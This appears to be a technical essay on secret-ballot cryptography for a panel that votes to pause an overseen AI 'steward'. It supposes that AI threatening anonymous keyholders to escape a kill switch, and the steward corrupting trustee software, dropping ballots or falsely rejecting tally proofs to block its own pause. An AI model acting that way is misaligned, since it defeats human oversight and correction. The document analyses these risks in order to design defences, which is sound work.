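A threshold ring signature proves that a certain number of people in a group signed, and reveals nothing else about who they were. Cryptographers have also tried to hide the signers from each other. Munch-Hansen, Orlandi and Yakoubov (2020), in *Stronger Notions and a More Efficient Construction of Threshold Ring Signatures*, tightened the definition so that even a fellow signer cannot identify the others. Aranha, Hall-Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extendability for threshold ring signatures* that this is difficult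 to achieve when the signers have to interact. FROST needs two rounds of interaction. Some ring designs let each person sign without contacting the others, which would suit correctors better, but a panel that adopted one would usually lose the ability to trace who signed.

### When silence is a vote

Anyone who can watch the correctors' network connections may be able to tell who approved without the signature. Suppose Correctors 1, 2 and 4 each send the combiner a message at three o'clock, Correctors 3 and 5 send nothing, and the steward pauses a minute later. Encryption hides the messages' contents, but correctors who refuse have no reason to send a share, so the watcher knows how all five responded.

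A failed attempt is just as visible to the watcher. If only Correctors 1 and 2 send shares, the panel produces no signature and the public may never hear of the vote, but the watcher still knows that those two wanted the pause.

FROST does not address this problem. Its messages must be authenticated, so that nobody can pose as a participant, but they do not have to be confidential. Connolly and colleagues say that FROST does not attempt to protect metadata (who contacts whom, and when), and they assume that the surrounding software will notice when a participant fails to respond. That assumption makes sense for a company whose servers share a signing key, but not for a panel of correctors, where outsiders should not be able to tell a refusal from an approval.

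To prevent this, every corrector sends a message on every proposal, whether or not she approves it. Her device encrypts the message for the combiner, pads it to a fixed length and sends it at a fixed time. The message contains her signature share if she approves and random filler if she refuses. Someone watching the network sees five messages of equal length at the same moment and cannot tell which contain shares. Elections that collect both yes and no votes already have this protection, because everyone who votes sends a ballot and the trustees decrypt only the total.

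Neither FROST nor TAPS prescribes such a rule, so its details here are inferred. In a two-round scheme, all five correctors would have to send and receive equal amounts of data in both rounds, including those whose filler the combiner will discard. A device would also have to send filler automatically when its owner is ill or out of reach, because her absence would otherwise show that she had not approved. A corrector who asks for a vote on a pause also reveals her view, unless the panel votes at set times whether or not anyone has made a request.

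Sending identical-looking messages hides approvals from people watching the network, but the combiner still decrypts each message and sees who approved. The system still isn't receipt-free, because a corrector could reveal the random number used in the encryption to prove whether they had sent a share or filler.

### Hiding who holds the keys

All these schemes assume that a coercer knows who the correctors are and wants to learn how they voted. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, instead relies on the coercer not knowing whom to threaten.

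Under the proposal, a very capable AI would run entirely on encrypted data, using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The AI could neither read its inputs nor produce intelligible outputs without a key. Custodians whose identities are secret would hold shares of that key, and a minimum number of them would have to take part whenever anything went in or came out. If they saw signs of bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to make the key permanently unrecoverable.

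If the AI in this design needs three of five custodians to run, any three can stop it by withholding their shares. On a panel that counts approvals, three correctors who stayed silent would instead leave the steward running. Destroying three shares, however, would dissolve the AI permanently rather than pause it.

One commenter objected that the AI could escape by threatening enough of the keyholders, along with the electricity company and the owner of the server room. The proposer replied that the AI would first have to break out of the encryption or manipulate people covertly, and would also have to know who the anonymous keyholders were. The proposer conceded to another commenter that humans remain the weakest link, and listed the enormous amount of computing the system would need among its limitations. Nobody in the discussion reported building or testing it.

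Hiding the custodians would give them some protection, because a coercer cannot threaten a person he cannot find, but they would be hard to hide for long. Somebody has to choose them and deliver the shares, and that person's records would be worth stealing. The custodians would also have to respond every time the AI received or answered a query, which would give anyone watching the network far more evidence of who they are than an occasional vote on a correction would. Anonymity also wouldn't stop a custodian from coming forward to sell her share.

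Anonymous custody would also make the arrangement hard for the public to trust. Outsiders could not check that five shares belonged to five different people, or that no single faction controlled three of them. Rost's requirement that identifiable human institutions hold the authority to dissolve a superintelligent system would be hard to meet with custodians whom nobody can name. If the correctors are known and only their votes are hidden, the public can at least see who holds the power. An anonymous custodian would still need a secret vote to protect her if a coercer identified her, and the proposal does not offer one.

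### The dispute over the tracing key

Hiding the approvers protects corrupt correctors as well as frightened ones. If three correctors took money to pause the steward during an attack, their private signature would not identify any of them. They could also sell their key shares, and the buyer could then sign as many corrections as he wanted.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, analyse a close parallel, in which a group shares the key that decrypts messages. If enough members cooperate, they can build a decryption program that doesn't reveal who made it, and sell it for what the paper calls a "risk-free profit". Boneh, Partap and Rotem therefore designed keys that leave a trace, so that an investigator who obtains the program can run test messages through it and identify at least one of the sellers from the output.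 They expect that the risk of exposure may deter people from selling. This is plausible, but their evidence is limited to proofs about the tracing, and they did not study how key holders behave.

They also describe a way around it. The sellers could keep the program to themselves, decrypt messages on request through an anonymous service, and shut the service down at the first suspicious test. TAPS would not have this weakness, because every valid signature contains the encrypted names of the people whose keys produced it, however the buyer obtained it.

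But tracing can only catch people who sign. A corrector bribed to refuse doesn't sign, and if the bribe works, the group may not produce a signature to trace. So tracing might deter people from forcing a correction through, but it wouldn't deter anyone from paying correctors to block one. It also doesn't show why people approved, so an investigator would still have to work out who was bribed, who was coerced and who was honest.

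A coercer who obtains the tracing key can read the names in every signature that the panel has ever published, including those of correctors who approved a pause ten years ago. A credible threat to steal the key might be enough to keep people from approving. The key therefore favours anyone who wants to block corrections, since it can expose people who approve, while bribes for refusals remain untraceable.

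Boneh and Komlo allow the panel to split the tracing key among several parties, and later designs add further safeguards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* that TAPS relies on one honest combiner and one honest tracer. Their system, DeTAPS, spreads both roles over many computers and runs them inside sealed hardware, so the operators cannot see the data. A group of notaries must also approve each trace. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) warn of an "almighty" tracer in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*. They propose HiTAPS, in which secretly chosen witnesses must cooperate before the tracer can read any names. In their prototype, combining a signature from five signers took 217 milliseconds and tracing one with five witnesses took 370 milliseconds, so speed would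 not be an obstacle for a panel.

With either design, a coercer would have to corrupt several people or machines to trace a signature without permission. But in both designs the signers choose the notaries or witnesses, so correctors who had taken bribes could choose people who would refuse to help an investigation. If an outside body chose them, it would know whom a coercer had to approach. DeTAPS also depends on the security of commercial chips, and a coercer as capable as the steward might well find a flaw in them.

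Letting the public trace would remove the need for a secret tracing key. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, a June 2026 talk, criticises earlier decryption schemes because only an authority with the tracing key can trace, and proposes a generalisation of them. Public tracing is attractive for decryption because the trace starts from a program that somebody sold and leads to the sellers. If it were applied to signed corrections, anyone could identify every honest approver, and the panel would be back to using an accountable signature.

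A panel that wanted some deterrent could limit the damage by replacing its keys regularly and destroying each old tracing key once the investigation period ended. Boneh and Komlo note that a TAPS signature is no different from a private one after the tracing key is gone. The correctors would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the key.

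## Counting encrypted votes without opening them

A threshold signature needs someone to collect the signature shares, and that person sees who approved. Electronic elections avoid this problem by collecting an encrypted yes or no from every voter and adding up the votes while they are still encrypted. The trustees who share the private key then decrypt only the total.

### Adding up five votes

The usual method is a variant of ElGamal encryption called exponential ElGamal. Let v be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A corrector's device picks a random number r and posts two numbers,

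c₁ = gʳ and c₂ = gᵛ × hʳ

where g is a public constant and h is the public key. The private key is the number s for which gˢ equals h. Multiplying ballots together adds up their exponents, so the product is an encryption of the sum of the votes. Cryptographers call encryption with this property additively homomorphic.

The small numbers that Keeler and Smyth use are enough for a panel of five. The constant is 5, the private key is 6 and the public key is 8, and all arithmetic again keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose three of the five correctors approve a pause:

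| Corrector | Vote | Random number | Ballot on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3 | (10, 7) |
| 2 | no | 5 | (20, 16) |
| 3 | yes | 2 | (2, 21) |
| 4 | yes | 7 | (17, 14) |
| 5 | no | 4 | (4, 2) |

Anyone can multiply the first halves together, which leaves 14, and the second halves together, which leaves 7. To decrypt (14, 7), the holder of the private key computes 14⁶, which leaves 3, and divides 7 by 3. In this arithmetic the answer is 10, because 3 × 10 leaves 7. 5³ also leaves 10, so there were three approvals.

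One person with the whole key could decrypt Corrector 1's ballot as easily as the total, so the panel divides the key. Suppose three trustees secretly pick the numbers 1, 2 and 3. They publish the remainders when 5¹, 5² and 5³ are divided by 23, which are 5, 2 and 10. The product of these leaves a remainder of 8, the public key. To decrypt the total, each trustee raises 14 to the power of her secret number and publishes the remainder. The three results are 14, 12 and 7, and their product leaves 3. The whole private key, which is the sum of the three secrets, would give the same result, but nobody had to add them up. Each trustee also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that she used the right number, so anyone can check the count.

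The trustees could do the same to a single ballot if they all agreed to, so secrecy in this version depends on at least one of them refusing.

A corrector could also cheat by having her device encrypt 3 instead of 1, which would count as three approvals and let her pass a three-of-five correction alone. Each ballot therefore needs a proof that v is 0 or 1. If v is 0, then c₂ equals hʳ, and if v is 1, then c₂ divided by g equals hʳ. The device must answer a challenge about each claim, and the two challenges must add up to a number it cannot choose. It can pick one challenge in advance and make up an answer to fit, but it can answer the other only if that claim is true. An observer learns that one of the claims is true but cannot tell which.

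### Shuffling the ballots instead

Other systems decrypt every vote, but only after separating the votes from the names. Several people, called mixers, take turns with the list of encrypted ballots. Each mixer multiplies every ballot by a fresh encryption of zero, shuffles the ballots randomly, and publishes the new list without revealing the shuffle. The multiplication changes how a ballot looks without changing the vote. For example, (8, 13) encrypts zero, and multiplying Corrector 1's ballot (10, 7) by it gives (11, 22), which still decrypts to yes. Each mixer also proves in zero knowledge that she neither altered nor replaced any vote. The trustees decrypt only the last list, and if even one mixer keeps her shuffle secret, nobody can trace a decrypted vote to a corrector.

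Mixing suits ranked or written-in votes, which are hard to add up. On a yes-or-no question, it produces five separate votes instead of a total, which gives the same information but takes more work. If the ballots carry no proof of validity, mixing also brings back the problem with write-in votes, because a coercer could order a corrector to encrypt 17 and then look for that number in the decrypted list.

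### How many trustees should have to agree

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the field's main academic society, had to void its online election. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation. The association had used Helios, a web-based voting system, and required all three trustees to take part in the decryption so that no two of them could open ballots without the third. One trustee irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could compute the result. The association decided to rerun the election with a key that any two of the three trustees could use.

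Key generation is simpler when every trustee is required. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE* that a dozen lines of Python are enough to generate such a key, and a knowledgeable trustee can read them during the ceremony. Helios, Belenios and the Swiss internet voting system all work this way. In a k-of-n version, each trustee also splits her secret into Shamir shares for the others. That takes several rounds of private messages and much longer code, which even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing on the spot.

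A rough calculation shows what the extra code buys. Suppose each trustee has a 5 percent chance of losing or withholding her key and a 5 percent chance of leaking it to a coercer, and that these events are independent:

| Trustees needed | Chance that nobody can compute the result | Chance that the coercer can open every ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

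The 5 percent figure is invented, but the rows would be in the same order for any small probability. The IACR's new rule makes a lost key harmless but makes collusion easier. Under a three-of-five rule, the coercer still needs three keys, as under the IACR's original rule, and the panel can lose two.

A learned society can repeat an election, but a panel trying to pause a dangerous steward might not get a second chance. A coercer who wanted to block the pause could also target the trustees instead of the correctors. If every trustee has to take part, he needs to stop only one, whatever threshold the correctors have chosen.

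Backup keys are an easier remedy, although each extra copy could be stolen. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting around a table who each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees can then decrypt.

The figures in the table are probably too optimistic, because real trustees do not fail independently. According to Benaloh and colleagues, trustees typically all run the same software from one supplier and press the buttons they are told to press. One flaw in that software could expose every key at once.

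A dishonest trustee can also rig the key when the group creates it. In the example, the third trustee could wait until the others had published 5 and 2, and then publish 8 instead of 10. The public key would become 5 × 2 × 8, which leaves 11. Because 5⁹ also leaves 11, she would know that the private key was 9 and could open every ballot alone. With numbers of realistic size, she would not know the secret behind the number she published, so careful protocols make each trustee prove that she knows hers. Benaloh and colleagues found that the method in one of the few papers to define k-of-n key generation for elections is open to this kind of attack when most trustees are dishonest. Belenios relies on that paper but adds a proof that prevents the attack.

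### Votes that need no trustees

A small group can do without trustees by using a self-tallying or "boardroom" protocol, in which the voters exchange public messages and any of them can compute the result. *BVOT* (Javani and Sherman, 2020) compares its protocol with four earlier ones, by Kiayias and Yung, by Groth, by Hao and colleagues, and by Khader and colleagues.

The protocol by Hao and colleagues is the quickest. Every pair of correctors uses public messages to agree on a number only they know. One later multiplies her vote by that number, and the other divides hers by it. Each corrector's mask is the combined effect of her four shared numbers, and the five masks multiply to 1.

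Suppose the masks are 4, 11, 19, 2 and 13, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Each corrector multiplies her mask by 5 for yes or leaves it unchanged for no, then posts the remainder after division by 23. With the same votes as before, they post 20, 11, 3, 10 and 13. Each number looks random by itself, but the product of all five leaves a remainder of 10, as does 5³, so there were three approvals. As in the system with trustees, each corrector has to prove that her vote is 0 or 1.

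The last voter can see the result early. If Corrector 5 waits until the others have posted, she can multiply their four numbers to get 22, then multiply that by her own mask to get 10, which shows her that the others cast three approvals. Had they split two to two, she would have known that her vote would decide the matter, and a coercer who had ordered her to vote last could have paid her only in that case. If she dislikes what she sees, she can post nothing, and then nobody else can compute the result.

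Javani and Sherman call a protocol fair if no voter can learn a full or partial count before voting, and robust if it can finish even when some voters try to prevent it. For a panel of five, their comparison comes out as follows:

| Protocol | Rounds of messages | Fair | Robust | Coercion resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiayias and Yung | 3 | No | No | No |
| Groth | 6 | No | No | No |
| Hao and colleagues | 2 | No | No | No |
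| Khader and colleagues | 3, or more if robust | Yes | Yes | No |
| BVOT | 5 | Yes | No | No |

Khader and colleagues make each voter commit to her ballot before anyone reveals one, and add a recovery round in which the remaining voters cancel a missing voter's mask. Another design has a trusted "control voter" cast a dummy vote last, so that no real voter goes last. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (2023) replaces the control voter with a channel that releases all the ballots at once.

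BVOT represents votes by prime numbers. If 3 stood for yes and 2 for no, three yes votes and two no votes would multiply to 108, and anyone could recover the count by factoring it. The real protocol gives each option several primes and disguises them. Each voter collects a disguised prime for her chosen option through oblivious transfer, which keeps the person handing out the primes from learning which one she took. The voters encrypt their primes under a joint key, so nobody can compute even a partial count until all of them have voted and begun to release their parts of the decryption.

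Javani and Sherman assume that voters will not sabotage the vote and do not want to be caught cheating. That may be true of a company board, but probably not of correctors under threat. In four of the five protocols, a single voter can stop the count by staying silent. On a three-of-five panel, one frightened corrector could therefore block a correction that should take three refusals to block. None of the five protocols resists coercion either. A BVOT voter can prove how she voted by handing over her disguised prime and the random number she used to encrypt it.

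Correctors who meet in a guarded room may be able to vote without computers, which would leave the steward no voting devices to tamper with. *Boardroom Voting* (Blanchard, Selker and Sherman, 2020) describes a protocol that uses foldable paper ballots and "visual secrets", images that are easy to remember but hard to describe. Voters can check the outcome without learning one another's votes. The designers call the work exploratory, and the panel would still need a digital signature to send the result to the steward.

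### Copied ballots and missing ballots

Encryption that lets people add up votes also lets them tamper with ballots they cannot read. Ben Smyth and Véronique Cortier discovered an attack on Helios that uses this weakness, and Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech explain it in *Vote-Independence* with three voters, Alice, Bob and Mallory. Mallory copies Alice's encrypted ballot from the board and casts it as her own without knowing what it contains. Alice's side now has at least two of the three votes, so the result reveals how she voted. The count also reveals Bob's vote, because it is three to nothing if he agreed with Alice and two to one if he did not.

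Copying works less well on a panel of five, but it still helps the coercer. Suppose every honest corrector is equally likely to vote yes or no. A coercer who controls one corrector and sees an ordinary count can guess another corrector's vote correctly about 69 percent of the time. If the corrector he controls copies the target's ballot, he is right 87.5 percent of the time. If he controls two correctors and both copy it, he is always right.

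Mallory can get past a check for identical ballots by multiplying her copy of Alice's ballot by an encryption of zero, as a mixer would. A better defence is to include the voter's name in the calculation that proves the ballot valid, because Mallory cannot make a new proof in her own name without knowing Alice's random number. Voting systems need this protection even if they resist coercion by the usual definitions. Dreier and colleagues found a protocol that meets those definitions but still lets an attacker link his vote to someone else's.

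The bulletin board is another weak point. Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi object in *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* that most proofs of ballot secrecy assume every honest ballot reaches the board unchanged. They describe an attack on Helios by a researcher named Roenne. The attacker intercepts Alice's ballot before it reaches the board, so Alice thinks something has gone wrong and votes again. The attacker then casts her first ballot as his own. The two ballots contain different random numbers, so nobody sees a duplicate. If Alice is one of only two honest voters, the result reveals her vote, as in Mallory's attack. Tying the ballot to Alice's name should prevent this too.

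Someone who controls the board can also expose a vote by deleting other ballots. If four of five ballots disappeared, the total would be the fifth corrector's vote. In Helios, a dishonest board can remove the ballots of voters who never check that theirs arrived, and can add ballots in the names of people who did not vote. In Civitas, a dishonest board can remove unchecked ballots but cannot replace them with its own. Cortier and colleagues therefore argue for several grades of ballot secrecy, depending on how many voters check.

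Five correctors can check their ballots far more reliably than a million voters can. The trustees could also refuse to decrypt anything until the board showed one signed ballot from each corrector. An absent corrector's device could automatically send an encrypted "no" vote so that her absence didn't block the count.

### What the steward may handle

The steward is always available and has to learn the result anyway, so a panel may want its help running the vote. It can safely multiply the ballots and check the proofs, because these tasks require no secret information and anyone who distrusts its total can repeat the calculation. But it is safest for the steward to hold no key shares. If it held enough to decrypt the total, it could also decrypt every ballot, and the correctors' votes would be visible to the system they were voting on.

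The steward could still obtain the shares through the trustees' software. Benaloh and colleagues warn that a corrupted device can display everything a trustee expects to see while leaking all her secrets. If the steward wrote or updated the program that every trustee ran, it could in effect hold all the keys, even though five people nominally held them. Benaloh and colleagues would ideally have trained trustees choose their own devices and software, but do not expect this to become common in public elections. They suggest secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A panel overseeing a steward would have only a few trustees and a great deal at stake, so it could afford to commission a separate program for each trustee.

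Letting the steward receive the ballots is riskier than letting it count them. A steward that ran the bulletin board could block its own pause by dropping an approval, or drop ballots to isolate one corrector's vote. Instead, several independent organisations could each keep a copy of the board that the steward could read but not change. When the trustees published the total and their proof, the steward would check both and obey if the number of approvals had reached k. If it falsely claimed that the proof was invalid, anyone could check the proof and show that the claim was false.

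### Ballots that a later breakthrough could open

Even a steward that can only read the board has a permanent copy of the encrypted ballots, with a corrector's name beside each one. ElGamal protects these ballots only as long as the random numbers behind them are too hard to calculate. Small numbers are easy to calculate, but no publicly known method can recover numbers of realistic size with today's computers. Keeler and Smyth note that a large enough quantum computer could recover them.

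AI may also weaken such assumptions. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm. The companies say the findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), which issues those standards, remains confident in them.

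Outsiders can only guess which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's list of algorithms to look out for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many systems use such curves for encryption and signatures. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives. Soghoian (2026) understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The public evidence therefore does not show that anyone can open ElGamal ballots. Some systems compute these ballots with elliptic curves, and others use remainders after division by a very large prime.

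A panel should plan for the possibility that quantum computers could break its encryption. Moving to new encryption protects future ballots, but not old ones that a coercer has already copied, and a corrector who approves a pause might need her vote to stay secret for the rest of her life. The post-quantum standards can't directly replace the current encryption, because they cover key exchange and signatures and don't provide a way to add up encrypted votes. A replacement based on the same mathematics as those standards would still depend on a calculation remaining hard.

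Moran and Naor proposed a stricter goal, everlasting privacy. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that a system with this property keeps votes secret without relying on any calculation being too hard for an attacker to solve. The integrity of the count may still rely on such a calculation, but an attacker would have to solve it during the election.

To achieve this, each corrector can publish a single number instead of a pair, such as the remainder when 5ᵛ × 10ʳ is divided by 23. Here v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and r is her random number. A yes vote with r = 4 gives 21, and so does a no vote with r = 19. Every number on the board fits both votes equally well, so no amount of computing power can determine her vote from the number.

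She splits v and r into shares and gives every trustee one share of each, so that the votes can be counted. Each trustee adds up the shares they have received, and the trustees combine only these sums. This gives the number of approvals and the total of the random numbers, which anyone can check against the product of the five published numbers. Somebody who discovered during the vote that 10 is 5³ could cheat by presenting a yes as a no, but the discovery would be useless ten years later.

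This protection has limits. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) proposes a system with everlasting privacy, but has to assume that the voter's device does not leak her vote or her random number. The shares must also reach the trustees safely. If a corrector sent them over an ordinary encrypted connection, a coercer could record the messages and decrypt them years later. The corrector could avoid this by handing the shares over in person in a guarded room.

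Voting protocols can even protect both secrecy and integrity without relying on calculations that are too hard for an attacker. *Information-Theoretically Secure Voting Without an Honest Majority* (2008) describes one that keeps votes secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power as long as one authority is honest, even if the vote fails. The length of each message grows with the square of the number of voters, but this would hardly matter for a panel of five. However, a single dishonest voter can make the vote fail, so a coercer could block a correction by controlling one voter.

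## Measuring what a result reveals about one vote

Encryption can hide every ballot, but the panel still has to announce a result, and people can draw conclusions from it. Küsters and colleagues use a number called the privacy level, δ, to measure how much the result reveals about one person's vote. δ ranges from 0, where even the best observer cannot tell a yes from a no at all, to 1, where the best observer always can.

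An observer watches one corrector, sees the result and makes the best possible guess about whether she voted yes or no. δ is the probability that he guesses "yes" when she voted yes, minus the probability that he guesses "yes" when she voted no.

In an ideal yes-or-no vote with full turnout, this number equals the δ for coercion resistance, so the values below also limit p − q in the bribe formula.

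Each value of δ applies to one observer and one result. In *Ordinos*, Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues extended the calculation from counts to any kind of published result. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), a voting protocol, has one δ for the public, who see only the announced result, and another for the talliers, who may learn the full count.

### Guessing a vote from the count

Küsters and colleagues calculate δ for an ideal system, which collects the votes, publishes a correct count and reveals nothing else. No real system that publishes a count can do better. The observer's best strategy is to ask, for each possible result, whether it would be more likely if the corrector had voted yes or if she had voted no, and to declare whichever vote makes it more likely. Let A(r, yes) be the probability of result r if she votes yes, and A(r, no) the probability if she votes no. Then

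δ = the sum of A(r, yes) − A(r, no) over every result r that a yes makes more likely.

Take a panel of five whose other four members are each equally likely to vote yes or no:

| Approvals announced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if she voted yes | 0 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Probability if she voted no | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 0 |

The observer should say "yes" when the panel announces three or more approvals. He then says "yes" with probability 11/16 if she voted yes and 5/16 if she voted no, so δ is 6/16, or 0.375.

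There is a shorter way to get this number. Suppose there are m other voters, each of whom votes yes with probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly i of them vote yes is

b(i) = m! / (i! (m − i)!) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

which is the binomial distribution. A yes from the observed corrector adds one to the count and a no adds nothing. An announced total of t therefore has probability b(t − 1) if she voted yes and b(t) if she voted no. In the example, the three results that point to a yes contribute

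(b(2) − b(3)) + (b(3) − b(4)) + b(4) = b(2)

and everything except b(2) cancels. The binomial distribution rises to a single peak and then falls, so the same cancellation happens for any m and p. For a published count, δ is the largest single probability in the binomial distribution of the other voters' approvals. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *How Private Is Your Voting?*, reached the same expression from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them.

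δ cannot be zero here, if only because a unanimous count reveals every vote. The formula also sets a minimum. Four other voters can produce five different totals, and the probabilities of those totals add up to 1, so the largest must be at least 0.2. It is exactly 0.2 only for a coercer who has so little idea how the others lean that he considers all five totals equally likely.

### How much a larger panel helps

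The next table gives δ for a published count on panels of four sizes. The columns headed "right guesses" give (1 + δ)/2, which is how often a coercer would correctly guess a corrector's vote if he had considered it a toss-up before seeing the count.

| Panel | δ if the others are evenly split (p = 0.5) | Right guesses | δ if the others lean heavily one way (p = 0.9) | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
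| 5 | 0.38 | 69% | 0.66 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.27 | 64% | 0.43 | 72% |
| 25 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.27 | 64% |
| 101 | 0.08 | 54% | 0.13 | 57% |

If each panel member is equally likely to vote either way, someone guessing one member's vote without seeing the count would be right half the time. Seeing the count lets him guess right about 19 more times in a hundred on a panel of five, 14 more on a panel of nine, 8 more on a panel of 25, and 4 more on a panel of 101.

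The values are higher when p is 0.9 because a corrector's vote is easier to infer when her colleagues are predictable. On the panel of five, the coercer expects the other four to approve. If he sees five approvals, he knows that she approved too. If he sees four, she most likely refused. The values for p = 0.1 are the same because the same reasoning applies with yes and no exchanged.

For all but the smallest panels, a simple approximation is close:

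δ ≈ 1 / √(2π × m × p × (1 − p))

δ is about 0.8/√m when p is 0.5 and 1.33/√m when p is 0.9, so halving it takes four times as many other voters. Even an evenly split panel would need more than 6,000 members to bring δ down to 0.01.

Public elections easily reach such numbers. In *How Efficient Are Replay Attacks against Vote Privacy?*, Mestel, Müller and Reisert (2023) calculated a δ of 0.003 for the 2016 Brexit referendum in Kingston-upon-Thames, where 85,270 people voted. Much of the secret ballot's reputation comes from counts of that size. But officials sometimes publish much smaller counts, even in public elections. In *Privacy in elections*, McIver, Rabehaja and colleagues (2017) point out that Australian officials may report separate totals for a remote polling place or a mobile one that visits nursing homes.

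Adding options to the ballot can also raise δ. Mestel and colleagues proved that δ for a published count depends only on the two least popular options, because a vote for a rare option is concealed by the fewest matching votes. Suppose the panel of five chooses between leaving the steward alone, pausing it, shutting it down and dissolving it, and each of the other correctors picks these with probabilities of 45, 45, 5 and 5 percent. The δ for telling a vote to shut down from a vote to dissolve is 0.83, and for telling a vote to pause from a vote to leave the steward alone it is still 0.38. The correctors who want the most drastic measures would therefore be the easiest to identify.

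### When the panel announces only the outcome

A panel could publish only whether the correction passed. Suppose the correction needs k approvals. It passes regardless of the observed corrector's vote if at least k of the other correctors approve, and fails regardless if fewer than k − 1 do. Her vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome, only when exactly k − 1 of the others approve. Voting yes rather than no therefore raises the probability that the correction passes by b(k − 1), which is the value of δ when the panel publishes only the outcome.

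Since b(k − 1) is one of the probabilities in the binomial distribution, it can never be larger than δ for the count, which is the largest of them. But it can be equally large. For the panel of five:

| Published result | δ at p = 0.5 | δ at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, 1 approval needed | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Outcome, 2 needed | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Outcome, 3 needed | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Outcome, 4 needed | 0.25 | 0.29 |
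| Outcome, 5 needed | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Full count | 0.38 | 0.66 |

If the others are evenly split and three approvals are enough, hiding the count does not lower δ. McIver and colleagues found the same with three voters and two candidates. Someone who knows nothing beforehand can guess a voter's choice correctly half the time. If he learns who won, he can guess that she voted for the winner and be right three quarters of the time. Learning the exact count does not improve his odds overall, but he can then tell whether the vote was unanimous, in which case he knows her choice for certain.

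When the others are very likely to approve, announcing only whether the correction got three of five approvals reveals far less about her vote than announcing the count, because the correction would almost certainly pass without her approval. The difference grows with the size of the panel. With a bare majority as the threshold and p at 0.9, δ for the outcome is about 0.005 on a panel of nine and less than one in a million on a panel of 25. Liu and colleagues proved that this δ shrinks exponentially with the number of voters unless the share of approvals required equals p. It then shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, as it does for a count.

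If δ were zero for the outcome, the corrector's vote could never change the outcome and would be useless. The outcome must therefore reveal at least a little about any vote that might decide whether the steward is paused, even if the panel publishes only the decision.

### Subtracting the votes a coercer knows

The table of panel sizes assumes that the coercer knows nobody's vote. If he knows some, because he bought them, watched them or cast them himself, he subtracts them from the count and studies the remainder, which Küsters and colleagues call the "pure result". Only the other correctors whose votes he does not know help hide the vote he is investigating, so m is the number of those correctors.

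On a panel of five, his knowledge has the following effect:

| Other votes he knows | δ at p = 0.5 | δ at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first known vote does not help a coercer on an evenly split panel, because the largest probability is the same for three coin tosses as for four. After that he gains quickly. A coercer who knows 96 votes on a panel of 101 in effect faces a panel of five. Knowing 50 raises δ only from 0.08 to 0.11, so he can learn many of a large panel's votes before the rest become easy to guess.

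Every corrector can subtract her own vote from the result, so the second row of the table, or a later one, applies to a coercer with an informant on the panel.

If the panel publishes only the outcome, a coercer has to choose the votes he controls more carefully. *Ordinos* describes a balancing attack, in which he casts them so that the honest votes are likely to end close to the threshold. Suppose three approvals are needed, p is 0.9 and he controls two correctors on the panel of five. If he makes both refuse, the pause passes only if all three honest correctors approve. The vote he is investigating then decides the outcome whenever the other two honest correctors approve, so δ rises from 0.05 to 0.81, the same as for a published count. A coercer who wants to block the pause would order both refusals anyway, so he gets the extra information without changing his instructions.

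Copying a target's encrypted ballot weakens privacy even more, in systems that fail to prevent it. Mestel and colleagues calculate that in a large election, r copies weaken privacy about as much as dividing the number of honest voters by (r + 1)², so a single copy is about as damaging as removing three quarters of them. In the Kingston referendum, 196 copied ballots would have raised δ from 0.003 to more than a half.

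### When an AI can predict the vote

δ measures what the result adds to a coercer's knowledge, which is different from how sure he ends up. McIver and colleagues separate the two by comparing how well an observer can guess before and after the announcement. A vote may be easy to guess even if the announcement reveals almost nothing, because the observer knew so much already.

The next table applies this to an evenly split panel of five that publishes its count. δ is 0.375 in every row, and only the coercer's earlier opinion of the corrector changes.

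| His belief beforehand that she will vote yes | Right guesses without the count | Right guesses with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 81.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.1% |

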